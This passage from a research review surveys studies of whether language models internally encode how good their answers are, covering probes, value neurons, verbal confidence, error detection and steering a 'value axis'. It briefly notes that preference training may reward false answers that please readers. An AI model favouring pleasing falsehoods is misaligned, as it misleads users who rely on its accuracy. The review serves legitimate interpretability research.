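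|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 60,000 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 16,000 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 9,000 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 6,000 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 8,000 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, a classifier trained on the text of the question predicted success slightly better than the direction in the hidden states. On the other factual datasets, the classifier lost much of its accuracy, while the direction mostly kept its accuracy. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about what each model tends to know, and this information carries over from one subject to another. Finding the direction also takes little data, since 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as the full training set.

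The direction worked on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but was close to chance on word problems. Probes trained on word problems did better on them, so the hidden states contained relevant information, but in a different direction. Directions learned on the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of these directions reflect cues specific to one set of questions.

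Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and the questions where this happened had the lowest scores. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers came from Mistral 7B, which gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, the creator of Winnie-the-Pooh, as 1892 instead of 1882. A direction that represented confidence would produce this pattern, but so would one that represented how well known a person is. In either case, the score only predicts how good the answer will be.

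### During reasoning

Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. They split each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the provisional answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct. They trained a probe to predict that judgment from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. Many of the best probes were linear.

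The six models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Five were trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. Each probe's training data came from at most 1,000 problems. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, there were 6,259 provisional answers for training the probe and 3,380 for testing it, and the AUROC was 0.84. The same model's probes scored 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on the harder AIME competition and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored above 0.9 on AIME, but the test set contained only 104 provisional answers to 25 problems.

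The probes transferred unevenly between subjects. On the Llama model, probes trained on GSM8K and MATH scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic puzzles, while the probe trained on logic scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the Llama model early, at the first provisional answer to which the probe assigned at least an 85% chance of being correct. This reduced the number of tokens the model wrote by 24% and its accuracy on MATH from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% reduced the number of tokens by 19% without reducing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but doesn't fully use this information.

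However, they did not compare the probe with a baseline given only the question. A score that reflected only difficulty would stop the model at the first provisional answer on easy problems and never stop it on hard ones. That might also save many tokens with little loss of accuracy, so the saving doesn't prove that the probe evaluates individual answers.

### On finished code

If the question stays the same and only the answer changes, the question's difficulty can't explain the result. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) gave models a correct and an incorrect program for the same task and subtracted one final hidden state from the other. They then found the direction along which these differences varied most across many pairs. They tested this direction by using it to pick the correct program from four candidates, so they report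 the share of correct choices rather than an AUROC.

They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two programming benchmarks:

| | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 457 | 151 |
| Direction | 50–56% | 41–61% |
| Asking the model, best version | 25–41% | 7–41% |
| Most probable program | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Random choice | 27.5% | 30.6% |

The direction could have picked up on the style of the correct programs. The correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from other language models. If the models merely couldn't judge correctness, choosing the most probable program should have done about as well as chance. On BigCodeBench it did far worse, which suggests that the reference solutions are written in a style to which language models assign low probability.

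In a second experiment, each model ranked ten programs it had written itself, which removed this difference in authorship. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted to that benchmark's pairs did worse than random choice for all four models. Mistral's top-ranked program was correct on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 3.5% for a random pick. Ribeiro and colleagues also fitted directions to a few tasks for which a single Llama model had written both the correct and the incorrect program. These directions beat random choice for three of the four models on each benchmark. Few of the differences were statistically significant, so the evidence that a model can recognise its own faulty code this way is weak.

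### Value neurons

The probes described so far mostly use the whole hidden state. Xu and colleagues looked for a small part of it that would be enough to predict answer quality. They call each number in a hidden state a neuron. Their "value neurons" are the ones that best predict value, which is the chance that an unfinished answer will end up correct.

They trained a two-layer probe by temporal-difference (TD) learning. A simpler method would train the probe to predict the final result from every token. TD learning instead trains each prediction to match the next one, and only the last prediction to match the result. If V is the probe's prediction and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the errors are

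δ = V(next state) − V(current state) during the answer,

δ = r − V(last state) at the end.

(Xu and colleagues also multiply V(next state) by a discount factor that is almost exactly 1.) Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the probe predicts 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.3, and the answer is wrong. The errors are +0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, and their squares sum to 0.19.

Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe trained directly on the final result can rely on fixed features of the question. TD learning discourages this but doesn't prevent it, since a probe that predicted the question's average success rate at every token would have no TD error until the end.

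To find the value neurons, they ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC barely changed even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They found the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and on tests of coding and instruction-following as well as mathematics.

Most of these readings were taken at the end of the question, where the predictions were only moderately good. The average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question, 0.60 for a linear direction like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest Qwen model, question length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both benchmarks. On a different mathematics test, readings at the last token of the answer mostly had an AUROC above 0.8. One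 would expect this improvement, because the hidden state can by then reflect the whole solution.

### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%. The table gives its accuracy after they removed different neurons from a single layer:

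| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

The value neurons clearly affect the model's performance, but it is less clear that they do so by representing value. A student who could no longer tell how well they were doing would make more mistakes, but their accuracy would be unlikely to fall from 75% to 1%. A drop that large suggests that the neurons also do something more basic.

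As evidence that the layer 2 neurons have a specific role, Xu and colleagues report that removing them hardly affected recall of facts. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one recall test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. But the larger drop on GSM8K could also occur because longer solutions give the damage more chances to cause a mistake. If it caused a mistake in 1% of steps, a one-step answer would be free of mistakes 99% of the time and a 70-step solution only about half the time.

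Another possible explanation is that the value neurons overlap with hidden-state coordinates that have unusually large values, which later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to reward. Xu and colleagues tested several such coordinates that earlier research had identified. Removing them lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, far less than removing the value neurons from the same layer did. Xu and colleagues still list this overlap as an unresolved problem, along with whether the probe would select the same neurons if trained on different answers. They describe the interventions as preliminary and credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

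The same caveat applies to their finding that value neurons recur across models. They selected the top 1% of neurons in a base model and in two models derived from it by reinforcement learning. When they compared the base model with each derivative, 28% or 29% of the neurons selected in either model were selected in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. The models may share a representation of value, or the derivatives may just have inherited a set of large coordinates from the base model.

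### Dopamine neurons

In the brain, dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues borrowed the name for neurons in a language model that track changes in the model's expected success. To measure these changes, they had the model finish a solution several times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the change is +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these changes from the hidden states, using only paragraphs where the change was larger than 0.3.

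A small share of the neurons was again enough. One of them, neuron 1517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem it had been likely to fail, and dipped when it made a mistake in a problem it had been likely to solve. These are selected cases, however, and the overall relationship between predicted and actual changes was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship).

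Even so, this result is harder to attribute to the question than the value neurons' forecasts are, because the question stays the same while the chance of success changes. When the probe was used to pick the best of four continuations at each paragraph, three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% for random picks and 67.3% when the models judged the options themselves. The probe may still have relied on signs visible in the text, such as the word "therefore" after a successful step.

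### Comparing answers to the same question

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much of a probe's AUROC difficulty could explain. The AUROC compares pairs of a right and a wrong answer, some from the same question and others from different questions, so

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions,

where λ is the share of pairs from the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in a same-question pair the same value, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5.

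Many experiments collect one answer per question, so λ is zero and the AUROC includes no comparisons between answers to the same question. Collecting more answers doesn't help much unless researchers report the within-question and between-question AUROCs separately. If λ is 0.02 and the between-question AUROC is 0.86, the total AUROC is 0.85 for a probe that can't tell good answers from bad ones within a question and 0.86 for a probe that does so perfectly.

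To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 was correct from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. This method had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text or the model's hidden states. Published probes of reasoning models mostly score between 0.79 and 0.95.

Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a solution. On 1,024 solutions to 128 problems, its AUROC was 0.849, close to the original result. Bulut then tested whether the probe could distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem, using 5,632 solutions to the 22 problems that had enough of both. The AUROC fell to 0.496 and stayed at chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens, so the earlier score had come from differences between problems.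 A new probe designed to ignore those differences did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens, but a further check showed that most of the signal came from three problems. In two of these, the wrong solutions were much shorter than the right ones.

These readings came early in the solution, so they don't refute the results that Zhang and colleagues got from probes trained at provisional answers. Bulut predicts that those results would also shrink considerably if the probes were tested only on telling apart right and wrong answers to the same problem. The data to check this should already exist, because the models often gave both right and wrong provisional answers to a single problem.

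One probe has done better than chance in such a comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The probe read activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, using only answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. Its AUROC across questions was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, based on 73 pairs. On a second set of questions, it did this best when the wrong answer would state its conclusion before the right one, so it may partly have been reading how soon an answer would come. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

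### Topic, style and visible text

Holding the question fixed removes the influence of difficulty and topic, but not of the answer's wording. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of the same 48 tokens, and this model did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore available to someone who could read the text but not the activations.

Sometimes the text of an answer predicts its quality better than the hidden states do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions from a set of premises. For one 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, scored 0.947, while a probe on the hidden states scored 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the errors were easy to see in the text.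 In the same experiments, probe readings taken before the answer did worse on new data than four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length.

A question's topic causes a similar problem when it correlates with correctness. A model usually can't answer questions about events after its training data ends. If a test mixes such questions with easy older ones, a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier that uses the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

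Another control is to train a probe on shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels only among hidden states from the same position in the reasoning, so the control probe can learn how often each position leads to success, but not which particular states do. Shuffling the labels among answers to the same question would similarly limit the control probe to learning how difficult each question is.

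A strong test would combine these controls. Researchers could sample many answers to each question, pair right and wrong answers of similar length and format, and train the probe on some questions and test it on others. They could then check whether the probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one more often than a separate language model given only the text. If it does, the hidden states contain information about the answer that the other model did not extract from the text.

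### Whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that passed this test might detect information that the model doesn't use. In the early stopping experiment, the model kept checking answers that the probe already rated as almost certainly correct. But developers often reward reasoning models only for a correct final answer, so training does little to encourage early stopping. The model may use the same information for something else, such as choosing which provisional answer to give in the end.

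Better evidence that a model uses such a representation comes from a narrower setting. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Turning off as few as three attention heads, the units that bring in information from other positions, could disable the model's checking of its own answers. This is a change in self-assessment itself, rather than a general fall in accuracy. But checking a Countdown answer only requires comparing a result with a target in the prompt, and a model couldn't detect an invented dissertation title that way. Experiments that steer the value axis offer a broader test of whether expected success affects behaviour.

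### Correctness and approval

Most of these probes predict whether an answer matches an answer key or passes a set of tests. Neither check measures whether an essay is dull or whether advice addresses what the user asked. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on open-ended writing, where rewards are hard to obtain.

An earlier paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), came closer to measuring predicted approval. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied small models after preference training, converting the models' activations into a smaller set of more interpretable features. They trained probes on these features to estimate the feedback that a text would have received during training, then compared the estimates with the true feedback to measure how accurately each model had learned what the training rewarded. They also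 checked whether GPT-4 judged the features that the probes associated with positive feedback to be relevant to the training task.

Such a probe could apply to any kind of writing, but it measures quality by the standard that training rewarded, which may favour false answers that please the reader.

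## What models report about their answers, and the signal behind the reports

Reading hidden states requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can ask a model whether its answer is right. The reply might reflect an internal evaluation of the answer, or it might only resemble what people tend to write after similar answers. Researchers first tested whether these reports were accurate. More recently, they have searched for the hidden states that produce the reports and found a signal that forms just after the answer, before the model processes any request for a rating.

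### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave base models questions on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematics and programming. They then showed each model its own answer as a "proposed answer" and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A). Answers from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be correct when their P(True) was above 50% than they were overall. This advantage grew with model size.

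With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%. Adding examples made the probabilities much more realistic but improved the AUROC less, so the examples seem mainly to have helped the model express a distinction it could already make. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, particularly when the answers were short. For example, if "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the attempts and "James Monroe" once, that is some evidence against Monroe.

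Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this is because a model's own answers tend to lie near its boundary between plausible and implausible. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the model judging them.

They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, a probability called P(IK), for "I know". The predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. The prediction therefore depended on whether the model had the answer available, not only on how obscure the question was.

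### When the evaluation happens

A model might evaluate its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and store the result. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. If the model's hidden state at the line break affected the rating, that would show the model had evaluated its answer before being asked, because the line break comes before the instructions.

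In the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply encode correctness. Adding this vector at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35, as expected if the model formed the evaluation at the line break and then passed it on. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

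The next experiment used patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. The researchers took 200 answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the input vectors of each answer's tokens with averages, so the model no longer had access to the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest rating. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer. Restoring the state at the line break brought back part of the confidence, most at layer 25, while restoring the state at the next token brought back almost none.

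In noising, the researchers leave the answer intact and overwrite one hidden state with an average over confident and unconfident cases. Overwriting the state at the line break disrupted the ratings somewhat, but overwriting the state at the next token did not. The model therefore normally uses the state at the line break, but it can also produce a rating in other ways.

The line break might still hold only a copy of the answer, which the model evaluates at later tokens. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved hidden states between questions. Inserting the line-break state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. Both effects exceeded the disruption caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings. An answer copied from another question should look wrong whatever its original rating, so copying would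 not explain why a state from a high-rated answer raised confidence.

Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking a control token, so the model did not produce the rating by attending back to its answer from the colon. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. In the long prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens between them.

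The stored evaluation does more than summarize the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues see this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the model's stated confidence was less accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

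The main results also held for ratings from 0 to 100, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, patching and swapping worked but overwriting the line break had no effect. Information about confidence had built up throughout the reasoning, so it was probably still available elsewhere.

### Verifying and correcting answers

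A stored evaluation can help catch mistakes only if it can disagree with the answer, as the second-order model requires. In their paper on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding and rate its confidence in each answer. They then gave the model a new prompt containing the question and its answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with "Y" or "N". Finally, the model received its own verdict and answered the question again.

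The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but it also endorsed 68% of its wrong ones. A standard measure of how well it told them apart is

d′ = z(share of correct answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed),

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A model that said "Y" equally often to right and wrong answers would have a d′ of zero. Here z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.68) is 0.47, which gives about 1.59. The paper reports 1.67.

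d′ measures how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, separately from its general readiness to say "Y". A judge with the same d′ but no leaning towards "Y" would say "Y" to about 80% of the correct answers and only about 20% of the wrong ones. Gemma missed most of its errors partly because it leaned heavily towards "Y". When it said "N", it was usually right. It said "N" to 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers and only about 110 of the roughly 5,460 correct ones.

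The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the line break, at layer 30. For comparison, they combined behavioural measures such as the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the strength of the verdict, depending on what they were predicting. The AUROCs were:

| What the score predicts | Answers | Behavioural measures | Line-break probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model says "N" | All 7,223 analysed | 0.908 | 0.986 |
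| Whether the model says "N" | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes its answer | 1,764 wrong answers | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is correct | 856 wrong answers that it changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The answers in the 0.958 row are all wrong, and the figure measures how well the probe predicts which of them the model will flag, not how well the model finds its errors. (Another analysis in the paper puts the figure at 0.892.) Over all the answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. The signal that forms at the line break is the model's assessment of its answer, and that assessment was favourable for most of the wrong answers.

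A model can judge its own answer to be wrong. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones the model would flag barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). If the model's verdicts had come from the probabilities that produced the answers, those probabilities should have predicted the verdicts much better.

The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Only about a third of the changes produced a correct answer, whether or not the model had flagged the error. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Kumaran and colleagues stress that the probe could predict which changes would succeed, while the behavioural measures could not. But the probe's AUROC of 0.614 is weak, and a control classifier using only word frequencies and text lengths scored 0.585 at predicting correct second answers.

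### Causal tests and replications

Patching gave results for error detection similar to those for confidence. In a sample of 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the state of the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered all of the loss, but that token carries the answer itself, so its effect is weak evidence about evaluation.

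Overwriting the line break alone had no effect. At layer 27, overwriting the last answer token reduced d′ to 0.82, and overwriting both positions reduced it to 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping versions of the evaluation. The line break's version is enough to restore most of the model's error detection, but the model can also detect errors without it.

Qwen 2.5 7B behaved much like Gemma on 3,500 questions, with a d′ of 1.63. Among its wrong answers, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.646 for behavioural measures. The probe also predicted successful corrections better, with an AUROC of 0.679 compared with 0.575.

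Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma label whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They analyzed only the "neither" cases, because Gemma rarely rejected its answers to the others. Gemma was much worse at spotting its errors on this task (d′ = 0.53), but the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.862. Success is easier to predict here than when a model must recall a new fact, because a model that rejects one of three labels has only two left.

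Probes trained on the language task predicted verdicts on trivia well (0.934), but probes trained on trivia did poorly on the language task (0.587). In predicting successful corrections, neither transfer was much better than chance. These results support a partly shared signal that an answer looks wrong, but not a shared signal that the model can fix it.

### What the reports leave out

Stated confidence conveys only part of the stored evaluation. Among Gemma's wrong answers, stated confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.958 for the probe. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss across 30 models, although it compares stated confidence with output probabilities, not hidden states. The two measures were only weakly related on individual items. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised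 stated confidence without bringing it closer to the output probabilities.

Some of the signal is lost in the last step, when the program reduces the probabilities of the possible ratings to a single rating. Suppose a model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4 after one answer, then gives "8" 0.6 and "9" 0.4 after another. Greedy decoding produces an 8 both times, but the weighted averages are 7.6 and 8.4. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, used these averages when they asked small models to rate states such as interest and wellbeing. The ordinary ratings collapsed to a few values. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the averages correlated with probe readings of the same states, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. These states are unrelated to answer quality, but the same method could work for confidence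 ratings.

Averaging ratings can't recover information that the ratings don't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the direction that best indicates accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction that controls stated confidence. Calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven when a method read the first direction and steered the second to match it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that respond to the model's chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect when a chain of reasoning was based on corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final output looked plausible.

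A probe can look better than a model's report simply because researchers train the probe on the outcomes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model with 8 billion parameters that forecasts events. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. Its stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. Rescaling them to match the model's record might close much of that gap. But on one set of questions, the stated probabilities also separated right forecasts from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.587), which rescaling could not fix.

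*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can decide whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even for identical answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement among repeated answers was more informative than either stated confidence or probes, but took about ten times as much computation.

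### The model's own answer, or any answer

In the verification prompt, Gemma's answer appeared after the words "Your answer". To find out whether the model would judge other answers the same way, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions and introduced them as "The candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions and at least 97% of its correct ones.

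Because the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that the evaluation is about the particular answer. The evaluation also doesn't depend on the model having written the answer, since a probe trained on Gemma's own answers predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong substitutes with an AUROC of 0.84.

Gemma's leniency towards its own mistakes could be favouritism. It could also arise because Gemma gave the answers to which it assigned the highest probability, so its mistakes are the wrong answers it is least able to reject. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the substitutes also differed from Gemma's answers in content.

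*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same error either in the model's own output or in text from someone else. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output that they did correct in a user's message. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarises the results, the average rate of this "blind spot" across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

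Here the source of the text does matter, but mainly to whether the model corrects an error. If adding the word "Wait" is enough to start a correction, the model could already recognise the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* links models' failure to correct their own errors to training data with few examples of self-correction. A model trained on such data would rarely write "Wait" after its own mistakes, whatever its hidden states represented.

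### Predicting oneself

A model might also have information about itself that no other model could get from observing its behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model might have to name the second letter of the country it would add to the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would add Togo, the right reply is "o". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

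Before fine-tuning, the models did no better than guessing the most common reply. After fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of tasks. GPT-4o, a more capable model fine-tuned on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%, and training on more examples did not close the gap.

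In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any examples of predictions about its new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it had not simply memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out internally what it would say and then identifies the property it was asked about.

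That would give a model special access to its answers but not to their quality, because whether Togo is a good answer depends on more than what the model would say. The advantage also disappeared in harder cases. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway its own answers, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

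### Whether the text is enough

Gemma's prompt contained both the question and the answer it evaluated, so another model could have read them and perhaps reached the same verdict. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success at answering exam questions. Given only the question, each model predicted its own success about as well as the other model did. When also given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, presumably because it knew more of the correct answers.

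Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the records of eight models and another only on the record of Gemma 3 27B. The first predicted Gemma's correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.865 compared with 0.811 for the second. They conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill that a model learns from past results and that doesn't rely on introspection.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. Models of similar size mostly get the same questions right and wrong, with about 80% overlap in factual tests. A probe that uses Llama's hidden states to detect whether Llama knows the answer will therefore usually be right about Qwen too. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

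On the factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states then did better than probes on another model's, for all three models on all three question sets. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics, perhaps because any model that processes a problem can represent its difficulty.

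Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022 with two models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only the first model could answer, the first put its chance of answering correctly at 46% and the second put its own at 41%. On questions that only the second could answer, the estimates were 41% and 48%.

These comparisons of hidden states used only the question, so they don't test the evaluation that forms after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues report that word frequencies and text lengths predicted Gemma's verdicts after it answered with an AUROC of only 0.564, but these features capture much less than a capable reader would. A better control would train a probe on a second language model's hidden states as it reads Gemma's questions and answers. The probe would predict which errors Gemma will flag, and its AUROC could be compared with the 0.958 from Gemma's own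 hidden states.

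## Steering the estimate of success, and shifting it with preference training

The evaluation Gemma forms after an answer comes too late to guide that answer. Jiang and colleagues looked for an estimate of success that changes while a model is still working, and named the direction they found the value axis. They shifted the estimate by steering and by training models to prefer particular words. The training experiment is the most direct test so far of whether preference training can change a model's internal estimate of how well it is doing.

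### Building the axis from a guessing game

Jiang and colleagues built the axis in the open model Qwen3-8B from 300 synthetic games based on 50 hidden rules, such as including a semicolon or mentioning a musical instrument. In each game, a player received paragraphs one at a time and rewrote them to satisfy one of these rules, seeing only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part in imitation of Qwen, which let the researchers choose when the player worked out the rule. From then on, the player satisfied the rule on the first attempt at each new paragraph.

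In the paper's example, the rule is to include a dash. The player first receives "The weather's nice today", guesses that the rule is about the past tense, and gets −1. It then tries a dash and gets +1. The next paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich", and the player immediately writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it".

The axis, v, comes from the first paragraph after the discovery:

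v = average over games of (mean hidden state after the rule is met − mean hidden state before it is met).

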